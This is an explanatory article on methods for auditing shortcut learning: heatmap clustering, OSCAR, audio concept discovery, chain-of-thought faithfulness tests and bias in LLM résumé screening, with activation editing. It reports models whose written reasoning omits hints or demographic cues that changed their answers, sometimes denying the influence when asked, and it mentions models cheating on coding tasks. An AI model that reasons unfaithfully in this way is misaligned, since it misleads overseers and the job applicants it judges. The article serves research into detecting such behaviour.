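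Cardozo and colleagues had to know the mark and train 140 networks with and without the flaw before the detector could judge another one, so it is not a tool for finding unknown shortcuts. They trained a separate detector for each mark, so the results do not show that a detector trained on squares would recognise a network that relies on stripes. The detectors could also have responded to some other effect of the two training procedures. The experiment shows that training on a shortcut can leave traces throughout a model's explanations, but an auditor with only one model has no way to interpret them.

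### Sorting heatmaps into groups

One way to make unsuspected patterns visible is to compare a model's heatmaps with one another. Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy, which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in the same paper as the horse tag, does this in four steps:

1. Compute a heatmap for every image of a class, using relevance propagation.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size, which speeds up the comparison and removes some noise.
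3. Measure how similar each heatmap is to the others, and use these similarities to sort the heatmaps into groups.
4. Check how clearly the groups separate, and show the distinct ones to a person.

The sorting uses a technique called spectral clustering. Delzer and Bender give one common way to measure the similarity of heatmaps *i* and *j*:

sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

Here ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖ is the distance between the two heatmaps, and σ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. The similarities form a table *S*. Dividing each row by its total, which is what multiplying by D⁻¹ does, and subtracting the result from the identity matrix gives

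L = I − D⁻¹S

The eigenvalues of *L*, a set of numbers that summarise its structure, include one close to zero for each well-separated group. Suppose two heatmaps mark the animal and two mark a corner of the photograph. If the similarity is 1 within each pair and 0.1 between the pairs, the eigenvalues are 0, 0.18, 1 and 1. The jump after the second eigenvalue, called an eigengap, indicates two groups.

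The deep network's heatmaps of aeroplanes had unusually large eigengaps. Lapuschkin and colleagues looked at the groups and saw that the heatmaps in one of them marked the borders of the pictures. From this group they discovered the blue padding that they had missed by eye.

SpRAy groups images by their heatmaps, so errors in the heatmaps can affect the groups. If the heatmaps highlight a watermark that the network ignores, the watermarked images may form their own group and mislead the auditor. A shortcut that affects every image in much the same way may not produce a separate group.

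Other automatic searches also depend on what their first step can pick out. A method called ACE cuts images into segments and tests each kind of segment as a concept, so nobody has to supply the concepts. When Adebayo and colleagues tried its segmentation on their planted signals, it isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

### How SpRAy fared in 2026

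Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy on nine versions of five datasets, under conditions they considered realistic for medicine, with little data and a very strong shortcut. In the strictest versions, the shortcut agreed with the correct answer in 98% of images. The training set contained 800 images, and only eight in each class went against the shortcut.

Networks trained on these data were badly flawed. One had to tell cancerous tissue from healthy tissue in images from two hospitals, whose slides had different colour casts. It was right on 99% of the validation images, which had the same bias as the training data, but on only 55.3% of test images in which hospital and cancer were unrelated.

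Delzer and Bender wanted SpRAy to label every image by whether it contained the shortcut feature. They tried different network layers, heatmap preparation methods and four clustering techniques, and inspected plots of the groups. They got usable labels for five of the nine dataset versions. SpRAy failed on both versions of a dataset in which a person's gender was the shortcut for hair colour. Gender shows in many small details of a face, such as beards, eyebrows and makeup, so the heatmaps did not form clean groups.

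It also failed on the tissue images just described, even though that network depended almost entirely on the shortcut. It did work on a second version of the dataset, in which one class was split evenly between the two colour casts. Group size may explain the difference, since a group of eight or ten images is easy to miss among hundreds. It also succeeded on a dataset of ovarian follicles with a shortcut that nobody had planted. Follicle size predicted the stage of growth, although it is not a valid criterion for the stage.

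An auditor might succeed where Delzer and Bender did not, because noticing that a suspicious group exists is easier than labelling nearly every image correctly. But Delzer and Bender knew the shortcut in advance, and some of the five successes still took extensive tuning. They doubt that someone without this knowledge could repeat those successes.

The study also used a generative model to search for shortcuts automatically. The model edits a photograph as little as possible, while keeping it realistic, until the classifier gives a different answer. In one example, the classifier labelled whether a person was smiling. The edit made a watermark in the corner bolder and left the mouth unchanged, and the answer changed to "smiling". Nobody has to suspect the watermark beforehand, and the changed answer is direct evidence that the classifier responds to it.

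Edits that people can interpret are hard to produce. Tiny, noise-like changes can flip a network's answer without revealing anything, and an edit that alters several features at once leaves the cause unclear. Delzer and Bender used a second network, trained on balanced data, instead of a human expert to judge the edits, so their results do not show how often people would notice the watermark.

### Finding where a known attribute acts

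Sometimes an auditor can name the attribute that worries them, such as sex, but not the visual details through which a network might exploit it. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method for this situation, called OSCAR. It compares three networks: the one under audit, one trained on the same task with data in which the attribute and the label were roughly unrelated, and one trained to predict the attribute.

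For each network, OSCAR computes heatmaps of the same test images, divides each heatmap into regions and ranks the regions by average importance. It then uses each region's median rank across the images to produce one overall ranking per network. If the audited network relies on sex, its ranking should resemble the sex predictor's.

Some resemblance is innocent, because any network that classifies faces will tend to favour the middle of the picture. OSCAR therefore uses a partial correlation, which removes whatever both rankings share with the balanced network's ranking. With *A* for the audited network, *S* for the sex predictor and *B* for the balanced network, it is

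r(A,S | B) = [r(A,S) − r(A,B) × r(S,B)] / √[(1 − r(A,B)²)(1 − r(S,B)²)]

Suppose *A* correlates 0.4 with *S* and 0.8 with *B*, and *S* correlates 0.5 with *B*. The numerator of the partial correlation is 0.4 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0, so the balanced network accounts for all of the resemblance. If *A* instead correlates 0.8 with *S* and 0.5 with *B*, and *S* correlates 0.4 with *B*, the partial correlation is 0.76.

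Achara and colleagues trained the audited networks on heavily skewed data. In the chest X-rays, for example, 4,975 of 5,000 women had fluid around the lungs, compared with 25 of 5,000 men. The partial correlations were 0.76 to 0.92 for the X-rays, 0.85 to 0.97 for hair colour and gender in photographs of faces, and 0.89 for Alzheimer's disease and sex in brain scans. As the researchers added training images that went against the pattern, the correlations fell to around zero for the X-rays and below zero for the faces.

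Linear probes did not track this change. In one face network, a probe for gender had an AUC of 0.982 with the most skewed data and 0.972 with balanced data. This is further evidence that a network does not necessarily use an attribute that can be decoded from it.

The attribute labels that OSCAR requires also allow a simpler test, which is to compare accuracy across groups. On balanced test images, one skewed face network was only about 21% accurate on its worst combination of gender and hair colour, which exposes the problem without a heatmap. OSCAR adds a map of the regions responsible. It marked mainly the lower part of the face in the face images, and areas spread over much of the image in the X-rays.

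The map is only as reliable as the heatmaps used to make it, and it makes sense only if the images are aligned so that each region always shows the same part of the body. The partial correlation also doesn't prove that the network used the attribute. Achara and colleagues tested its significance by shuffling the regions 10,000 times, which probably overstates the significance because neighbouring regions tend to get similar scores. OSCAR also cannot find a shortcut linked to an attribute that nobody recorded.

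### Asking language models to name the shortcut

Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, remove the need to name an attribute. Their method gives the auditor a list of words instead of a heatmap, and it needs only the classifier's inputs and outputs. It works in four steps:

1. Divide a recording into pieces of a tenth of a second, silence random selections of them, and record how the classifier's output changes. As in LIME, a simpler model fitted to these results scores the importance of each piece.
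2. Keep the most important tenth of the recording and silence the rest.
3. Ask six audio-language models to describe what remains.
4. Have a text model condense each audio model's descriptions of 30 recordings into five concepts that recur in one class and not in the others. Keep a concept if at least three of the six audio models produced it.

To test the method, the researchers chose five classes of sound and paired each with another sound that often accompanies it in real recordings. For each pair, they trained one classifier on recordings in which the accompanying sound was always present in the target class, and another on recordings without it. They counted the shortcut as learned if the first classifier did significantly worse when the accompanying sound was missing. Each score below is the average of the recall for the target class and the recall for everything else.

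| Target and accompanying sound | Score with the sound | Score without it | Concepts found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | Laughter, applause |
| Dog, clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | Dog barking, sneezing, grunting, whimpering |
| Bird, wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | Bird chirping, continuous sound |
| Car, male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | Male speech, car engine |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | Speaking, water splashing |

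Four of the five classifiers had learned the shortcut. For three of them, the method named the accompanying sound. For the fourth, the sound was wind, which the method described only as "continuous sound", but an auditor could identify it by listening to the recordings. The fifth, the dog classifier, had not learned to rely on the clock, and the method did not mention a clock. Nobody had told the language models which sounds to look for.

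None of the accompanying sounds appeared in the lists for the classifiers trained without them. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had also explained those classifiers' decisions on recordings with laughter or speech, but they do not report doing so. The method may therefore list laughter whenever it is prominent in a recording, even if the classifier ignores it, just as heatmaps mark a watermark that a network ignores.

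Bolaños and colleagues report no false alarms, but they counted a clean classifier's list as correct if it included the target sound, whatever else it contained. The clean applause classifier's list also included "crowd noise", "explosion" and "beep". They attribute "explosion" to language models misidentifying applause, and "beep" to music that the silencing had cut short, since 15 of the 30 recordings contained music. They suggest that such extra concepts can point to real shortcuts in the data, but they did not test whether the classifier used the music. In these lists, five language models supported "laughter" and four supported "beep". An auditor who did not know how the data were made would have to remove each sound from the recordings to find out which one the classifier relied on.

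## Written reasoning as an explanation

A language model is a network that produces text one word, or part of a word, at a time. Many write out a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning, before they answer. If this reasoning is faithful, an auditor could discover a shortcut by reading it, without having to suspect the shortcut first.

Unlike a heatmap or a SHAP score, a chain of thought is written by the model itself, before the answer. Each new word depends on all the text so far, so the reasoning can affect the answer. But that text also includes the question, and the model may get its answer directly from the question, whatever the reasoning contains. Researchers therefore test whether the reasoning mentions what influenced the answer, and whether the answer depends on the reasoning.

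### The hint test

To test whether a model's written reasoning mentions what influenced its answer, researchers add a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a sentence stating that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. They ask the question with and without the hint, keep the cases in which the answer changed to the hinted one, and count how often the reasoning acknowledges the hint. The hint serves the same purpose as the planted tags and watermarks in the tests of heatmaps.

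The method goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023). According to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the prompt in that work included worked examples that favoured a particular answer. The model's answers followed the bias, but its reasoning gave other reasons and did not mention the examples.

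Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, and researchers then add to each question a hint towards an answer the model did not give. With the hints, the model gives the hinted answer 200 times, and its reasoning acknowledges the hint in 90 of those cases, a raw rate of 45%.

However, a model's answers can vary from one run to the next. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) points out that a model that gives the hinted answer might have given it anyway. Suppose the researchers ask the 1,000 questions again without hints, and 40 answers change to the one the hint would have suggested. The hint then accounts for only about 160 of the 200 changes, and the corrected rate is 90/160, or 56%. In symbols,

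R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

score = min(1, m / R)

where *p*₁ is the share of hinted answers with the hint (0.20), *p*₀ is their share without it (0.04), and *m* is the share of hinted answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint (0.45). Here *R* is 0.8 and the score is 0.56. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) use this correction in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, and so does *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026).

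The correction favors the model. The hint may also have influenced some of the 40 answers that would have changed anyway, so *R* is a minimum. A model also gets a perfect score if its reasoning credits every hint, including those it ignored. *CRoS* (2026) instead reduces the problem of chance by using open-ended questions, where a model is unlikely to guess the hinted answer.

A hint's influence is also a matter of degree. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) asked three small models the same questions 200 to 500 times with and without hints. On average, a hint multiplied the odds of the suggested answer by about the same factor whether that answer had been likely or unlikely. If the factor is 3, an answer given 25% of the time without the hint rises to 50%, and one given 50% of the time rises to 75%. The hint accounts for at least half of the suggested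 answers in the first case and at least a third in the second, but nobody can tell from a single response whether the hint changed the answer.

In the same experiments, a hint attributed to the user's dog worked about as well as one attributed to a friend. Models sometimes acknowledged the hint's influence in their reasoning. One wrote, "I must trust the Dog's intuition." Guo and colleagues quote such passages as illustrations, so the quotations do not show how common these acknowledgments are.

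### How often the reasoning acknowledges the hint

The best evidence for written reasoning comes from reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems at length, largely by rewarding correct final answers. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) compared three of them with ordinary language models on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. The table gives the percentage of answers changed by a hint for which the reasoning acknowledged the hint's effect.

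| Hint | Qwen reasoning model | Gemini reasoning model | DeepSeek-R1 | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 47 | 68 | 59 | 13 |
| A black square beside one option | 17 | 35 | 25 | 3 |
| A long argument for one option | 16 | 47 | 34 | 2 |
| An answer inserted as the model's own earlier reply | 10 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The ordinary DeepSeek model acknowledged the professor only 7% of the time. When the user objected and asked "Are you sure?", every model's acknowledgment rate was close to zero.

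Reasoning models write two to five times as much as non-reasoning models, so they might mention more hints only because they mention more of everything. Chua and Evans tried to rule this out by counting only reasoning that described the hint as changing the answer. The reasoning models also did better on a measure that penalises false acknowledgements. Chance probably has little effect on the comparison, because unrelated variation changed 1% to 5% of answers, while the hints typically changed 10% to 30%.

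Training may explain part of the gap. Developers of ordinary models have often rewarded responses, including the reasoning in them, that people rate highly, and raters may prefer a tidy argument to an admission that a hint influenced the answer. When Chua and Evans had the language model GPT-4o compare pairs of responses with the same answer, it rated the one that did not mention the hint higher in 63% to 71% of pairs, excluding ties.

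*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) reports as its main finding that even reasoning models often fail to mention hints that changed their answers. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), the study used six kinds of hint, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that changed its answers 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Chen, Benton and colleagues also trained models in a setting that rewarded using a hint. The models used the hints more, but their reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

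Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions from MMLU and a set of graduate-level science questions. In 10,276 cases, a hint changed the model's answer to the hinted one. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, with rates ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not consistently have higher rates.

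The rates also depended on the kind of hint and the counting method. In the main method, another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. The second method counted any reasoning that contained certain keywords, such as "professor says", and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three models.

| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Keywords, then panel |
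|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer that the automatic grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A stolen answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The reasoning almost always mentioned the professor, but the judge found it relying on the professor's opinion only about half the time. An auditor would therefore usually learn that the hint was there, but not that it had decided the answer. Young suggests that safety training encourages models to discuss rule-breaking, which would explain the high rates for the stolen key and the grader.

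Young did not correct for chance. This probably matters most for the lowest figure, 35.5%, because the hint about an earlier answer changed only about 11% of answers. If 3% would have changed to the same option anyway, the corrected rate would be about 49%.

A simple keyword count found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final responses. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Someone who reads only the final response would miss most of these mentions.

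### A lower figure from a different count

In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) reports a much lower rate. In December 2025, Mehta tested 11 models with hints that either tagged a wrong answer as verified or gave the opinion of a user described as usually correct. The models' reasoning mentioned the hint in only 20.7% of cases. The rate was 2.0% for GPT-5.2, 7.0% for Claude Opus 4, 32.3% for DeepSeek-R1 and 48.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

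These rates cover every question with a hint, including those where the model did not follow it. In one example, a tag marked "General Development Plan" as the meaning of GDP. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "Gross Domestic Product" and explained why, without mentioning the tag. Mehta counts this as a failure to acknowledge the hint, but a faithful explanation could leave out the hint because it had not changed the answer.

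A separate count in the paper is closer to the usual hint test. Models chose the hinted answer 1,281 times and mentioned the hint in 899 of those cases, or 70%. The rate would be lower in ordinary use, because about a third of all trials included an instruction to look for hints and report them. The reasoning mentioned the hint in every one of those trials, so all 382 omissions came from trials without the instruction.

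Mehta also asked the models afterwards whether they had noticed a hint. They said yes in 99.4% of the ordinary trials, and Mehta concludes that the omissions were deliberate. But the follow-up question itself may have prompted these confirmations, since models told to look for hints in questions that had none still reported one 68.2% of the time. The tally also includes 317 cases in which a model followed a hint, did not mention it and denied it when asked. This is inconsistent with a 99.4% confirmation rate, unless the models were denying that the hint had influenced them rather than that it was there.

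DeepSeek-R1 appears in all four studies, with rates of 59% (for the professor's opinion), 39%, 74.8% and 32.3%. The differences probably come from how the hints were worded, the model version and the counting rules, so none of these figures is a fixed property of the model.

### Needed and decorative reasoning

A model may need its written reasoning to reach its answer, or the reasoning may be decorative, meaning the model would have given the same answer without it. Lanham and colleagues developed two tests to distinguish these cases. In the truncation test, they cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an immediate answer. In the error-insertion test, they introduced a mistake into one sentence, let the model continue from there, and checked whether the answer changed.

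In one question, 30% of a population owned a television and 24% of those owners had at least four. In its written reasoning, the model multiplied the two figures and reached the correct answer, 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and then chose 4.67%. The answer therefore depended on the written calculation, even though the question still contained the correct figure of 24%.

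The table shows four of the eight tasks the researchers gave to a model with 175 billion weights. Each test score is roughly the chance that the answer changed when they cut or altered the reasoning, averaged over the different points where they did so.

| Task | Truncation | Inserted mistake | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
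| Logic questions | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| Easy science questions | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The written reasoning had almost no effect on the model's answers to the easy science questions, but it often determined the answers to the algebra problems. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots gave no gain in accuracy, so the benefit came from what the model wrote rather than from the extra computing time.

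More capable models may need written reasoning less. On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed a 13-billion-weight model's answers more often than the largest model's. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) notes that this result comes from one family of models. The form of the reasoning also matters. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) found that errors inserted into the reasoning changed the answer much more often when the model had split the question into smaller ones.

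This distinction suggests a defence of written reasoning. *Opening the Black Box*, a survey by Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), reports that such reasoning helps mainly with mathematics and logic and often makes little difference on MMLU. Most hint tests use MMLU questions, and a model can follow a hint without working anything out, so these tests may mostly measure reasoning that the model did not need. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) argued that reasoning becomes informative when a model needs it, and in their experiments it nearly always revealed what they were looking for. Bürger and colleagues, who describe that work, also cite a study in which reading the reasoning reliably exposed models that cheated on programming tasks.

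### Omissions in needed reasoning

Bürger and colleagues tested this defence on hard problems. In one, Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, had to choose among ten thyroid conditions from a patient's laboratory results, medical history and other details. They kept only cases in which the model, without reasoning, had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis. They then removed one detail at a time, such as the patient's sex, and compared the model's answers with and without it over as many as 2,000 runs.

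Suppose the model makes the correct diagnosis in 50% of runs when the record includes the patient's sex and in 40% when it doesn't. By the formula above, *R* is (0.5 − 0.4)/0.5 = 0.2, so the patient's sex influenced at least a fifth of the correct diagnoses. In the study, *R* averaged 19% for sex and 24% for a detail listed as "query on thyroxine", among patients for whom the detail made a clear difference. The models' written reasoning almost never gave either detail as a reason. Models often repeated the whole patient record at the start, but the researchers did not count this as acknowledging an influence.

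The omission does not mean that the model used a shortcut. The patient's sex made the correct diagnosis more likely, and a doctor might well consider it relevant. But the reasoning would have been just as uninformative if the influence had been improper, as when language models that assess job applicants are influenced by race and gender but leave them out of their reasoning.

One possible explanation is that the model needed the reasoning for other parts of the problem, such as interpreting the laboratory results, and considered the patient's sex only at the end. To test this, Bürger and colleagues took reasoning the model had written without knowing the patient's sex. They inserted the sex at the point where the model had settled on an answer, left the reasoning unchanged and recomputed the answer. This produced only about 7% of the full effect, so most of the influence of the patient's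 sex must have come through the reasoning, even though the model did not name that influence there. For the thyroxine detail, the figure was about 14%.

These results show that even reasoning the model needs to reach its answer can omit an influence, but they do not refute the defence entirely. A patient's sex can bias many small judgements without needing a separate reasoning step. Bürger and colleagues expect reasoning to be more revealing when the model has to work through the influence over several consecutive steps, as it might when planning how to cheat on a programming task. Shortcuts are usually simpler than that. Bürger and colleagues also tested only models with at most 31 billion weights, because each measurement takes thousands of runs.

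### Whether an omission makes reasoning unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that omitting a hint does not by itself make reasoning unfaithful. A short text cannot record everything that happens in a network, so the reasoning may be accurate but incomplete. They define reasoning as faithful if it matches the computation that led to the answer. If faithfulness instead means naming what caused the output, leaving out a decisive hint makes the reasoning less faithful, even if every sentence in it is accurate. An auditor looking for shortcuts needs the second kind of faithfulness, because an incomplete account can hide a shortcut just as a false account can.

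Zaman and Srivastava tested whether the incomplete reasoning affected the answer by separating two ways a hint can influence that answer. Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 10% without the hint. If adding the hint but keeping the reasoning written without it raises the probability to 30%, the direct effect is 20 percentage points. If leaving out the hint but inserting the reasoning the model wrote with it raises the probability from 10% to 50%, the indirect effect is 40 points.

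With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models tested, even when the reasoning did not mention the professor. The hint changed the reasoning, which in turn changed the answer. This agrees with the thyroid experiment and is good evidence that such reasoning affects the answer. But it also means that an argument can pass on a hint's influence while appearing independent of the hint.

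If the reasoning is merely incomplete, further attempts may fill the gaps. Zaman and Srivastava therefore ran each question 128 times and calculated the chance that at least one of *k* attempts mentions the hint. If *c* of *n* attempts mention it, this chance is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. If 4 of 20 attempts mention the hint, one attempt has a 20% chance of revealing it and five have a 72% chance. For the professor hint, one model reached nearly 90% with 16 attempts, while the other two small models stayed below 50%. For hints in metadata or black squares, extra attempts hardly helped the small models.

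A high figure is compatible with frequent omissions, because a model that mentions the hint in only 13% of its attempts has an 89% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16. The language model that judged the reasoning was also unreliable. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and false reports accumulate with more attempts. A lack of space does not seem to explain every omission, since Chen and colleagues found that reasoning tended to be longer when it left out the hint than when it acknowledged it.

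An auditor could still sample the reasoning repeatedly to look for possible influences, since a single mention of a professor or a patient's sex is enough to suggest what to remove from the input. But this works only if the reasoning mentions the influence at least occasionally. In the thyroid experiment, Bürger and colleagues sampled at least a thousand chains of thought for many of the patients, and the influence of the patient's sex was visible almost only in the answers.

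## Hiring decisions by language models

Employers use language models to screen job applications. Deciding on merit here means judging skills and experience and ignoring the race or gender that a name suggests. In a counterfactual test of this, researchers can give a model two copies of a résumé that differ only in signals of race or gender, such as the name and pronouns, and compare its decisions. Because the qualifications are identical, a consistent gap between the groups must come from the signals, regardless of the model's written reasons. Economists have long used matched résumés to measure discrimination by human employers.

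### Company context and anti-bias instructions

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave language models just over a hundred real résumés from information technology and asked whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt contained one of four instructions against bias: a short reminder that discrimination is illegal, a long warning against favouring or penalising any group, an instruction to check the assessment for hidden assumptions, or a statement of fair hiring principles, which was the longest.

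In the simple setting, the prompt contained little besides the résumé. In the realistic setting, it also named a company, such as Meta, and quoted the description of its culture from its careers page. The table gives the results for Meta, averaged over the four instructions. The gap is the interview rate for Black candidates minus the rate for White candidates, in percentage points.

| Model | Gap, simple | Gap, realistic | Interview rate, simple | Interview rate, realistic |
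|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | 87% | 40% |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 86% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.1 | 8.9 | 84% | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 8.4 | 80% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 1.1 | 6.6 | 75% | 59% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 93% | 83% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | 95% | 80% |

The gap was close to zero in the simple setting and reached almost 12 points in the realistic one. Clear gaps consistently favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men, though the gender gaps were usually smaller. The gaps also differed widely between instructions, which the averages don't show. GPT-4o's racial gap in the realistic setting was 1.3 points with the legal reminder and 9.6 with the instruction to check for hidden assumptions.

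Part of the reason may be how selective the models were (see the last two columns). A model that interviews 95% of candidates makes few close decisions, so a slight preference for one group rarely changes the outcome. The company text made every model more selective, and among the four open models (Mistral and the three Gemmas), the two that became most selective had by far the largest gaps. But selectivity doesn't explain everything. With the long warning against discrimination, GPT-4o's interview rate fell from 69% in the simple setting to 61% in the realistic one, while its gap grew from 0.5 to 7.1 points.

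Small changes to the task also affected the gaps. When Karvonen and Marks asked GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a sentence or two of reasoning before the decision, the models' average gaps were between 0 and 4 points. When they also told the models that only the top 10% of candidates should get an interview, the gaps rose to between 5 and 8 points. An employer who tested only the first version might conclude that written reasoning had solved the problem.

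The researchers suspected that Meta's statements about diversity caused the preference, but the gaps stayed about the same when they deleted those statements. The direction of the bias therefore remains unexplained.

### Reasoning that omits race and gender

To find out whether the written reasoning revealed the bias, Karvonen and Marks searched it for keywords and had GPT-4o review it. They found no mention of race or gender in any setting where the three models showed a significant gap.

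They then examined Claude Sonnet 4, which can reason at length before it answers. In a setting where it selected Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often, its decision on 63 résumés changed when the demographic signal did. Its reasoning did not acknowledge race or gender in any of these cases.

In one pair, the candidate was named Tamika Williams in one copy and Todd Baker in the other. Both had about 20 years of experience, an engineering degree and a background in government and military work. The model's reasoning listed that background as a concern in both cases. The model recommended interviewing Williams, with the explanation that the "core IT skills are transferable". It rejected Baker, with the explanation that the same background might keep him out of the top tier. Each explanation is plausible by itself, and only the comparison shows that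 the stated concern did not determine the decision.

Some of the 63 decisions may have changed by chance, but correcting for this, as in the hint test, would leave the acknowledgment rate at zero, because the model acknowledged the influence in none of them. However, the model had more reason to omit the influence here than in most hint tests. The prompts told it not to discriminate, so citing a candidate's race as a reason would have meant admitting that it had broken that instruction.

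The omission is not universal. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on the same collection of résumés, paired with job descriptions. One language model read 30 of the 1,336 résumé-and-job pairs and proposed attributes that might affect the decision. Language models then rewrote the résumés to add or remove each attribute, and the researchers compared the decisions. They reported a bias as unmentioned only if the reasoning cited the attribute in at most 30% of the responses where the decision changed.

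The unmentioned racial and gender biases mostly favoured Black and female candidates, by about 3 to 5 percentage points. But the researchers excluded many other results because the models had cited the attribute being tested. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, cited race too often in one test to be included. In two others that used names associated with Black or White people, it rarely cited race and favoured Black candidates by 3.0 and 3.7 points. Even a statement that race was "not a factor" counted as citing it, so some of the excluded reasoning may not have revealed the bias either.

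Arcuschin and colleagues did not have to choose the attributes themselves, so their method can help find shortcuts that nobody suspects. They also found that one model, QwQ-32B, favoured applicants with better Spanish by 4.0 points, although its output did not mention this. A person still has to decide whether Spanish is relevant to the job, and therefore whether this preference is a bias in the ordinary sense.

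### Affine concept editing

Since instructions did not reliably remove the bias, Karvonen and Marks tried to remove the information about race and gender from the activations while the model was running. Their method, affine concept editing, finds a direction in the activations that separates two groups, as a concept activation vector does, and then moves every activation to a neutral point along it. For each layer, the steps are:

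1. Run the model on texts that signal one group or the other, such as texts with White and Black names, and average the activations for each group. Call the averages r₊ and r₋.
2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each number in the result by the standard deviation of that activation, and scale the result to length 1. This is the direction *u*.
3. Find where each average lies along *u*, and take the midpoint *b* = (r₊ · u + r₋ · u)/2.
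4. When the model processes a résumé, shift each activation vector *v* along *u* until it lies at *b*.

For one attribute, the shift is

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

The researchers compute *u* and *b* separately for race and gender, then subtract both corrections at every layer and for every word or part of a word in the prompt.

Suppose the two groups' average positions along the race direction are 3 and 1, so the midpoint is 2. If the direction is the unit vector *u* = (0.6, 0.8) and a candidate's activation vector is *v* = (2, 2), the candidate's position is 2 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.8. The edit subtracts 0.8*u* from *v*, which gives (1.52, 1.36) and moves the position to 2. It would also move a candidate at 1.3 to 2, so the two would no longer differ along this direction. The edit doesn't change anything at right angles to *u*.

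A simpler edit sets every activation to 0. In the example, neither group lies near 0, so the rest of the network would receive values that it rarely gets. When the researchers tried this edit on the Gemma-3 models, the models could no longer produce valid answers.

### Results of the edit

The edit needs access to a model's activations, so Karvonen and Marks could apply it only to the four open models. In the realistic Meta setting, it reduced the average racial gaps from between 2.1 and 11.6 points to about half a point or less in either direction. Across all settings they tested, the average gaps for race and gender stayed below 2.5 points and were usually below 1. Results for individual instructions varied more, and the edited Gemma-3 12B still favoured women by 5.4 points when instructed to check for hidden assumptions.

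To measure any loss of general ability, they tested the models on MMLU exam questions. Accuracy fell by 0.1 percentage points for Mistral, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B.

The edit also changed how many candidates the models accepted. These are the average interview rates in the Meta setting for the two models with the largest gaps.

| Model | White, before | Black, before | White, after | Black, after |
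|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 34% | 46% | 33% | 33% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 48% | 59% | 67% | 67% |

For Mistral, the edit lowered the acceptance rate for Black candidates to the rate for White candidates. For Gemma-3 12B, it raised the rates for both groups well above where either had been. Karvonen and Marks attribute these changes mainly to the correction of bias. But removing a preference for one group does not explain why Gemma-3 12B accepted more candidates from both, so the edit must have changed something else that affected its decisions.

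### What the edit reveals about the cause

The matched résumés had already shown that the names and pronouns caused the gap. Unlike a probe, the edit tests whether the model uses the information about race in its activations. If the gap had come from some property of the names unrelated to race, moving the activations along the race direction should have left the gap in place.

Karvonen and Marks computed the directions from scenarios that a language model invented, covering many kinds of decision, rather than from the résumés. This makes the evidence stronger, because the directions could not have been fitted to peculiarities of the résumés or the company text, and using them still removed most of the gap.

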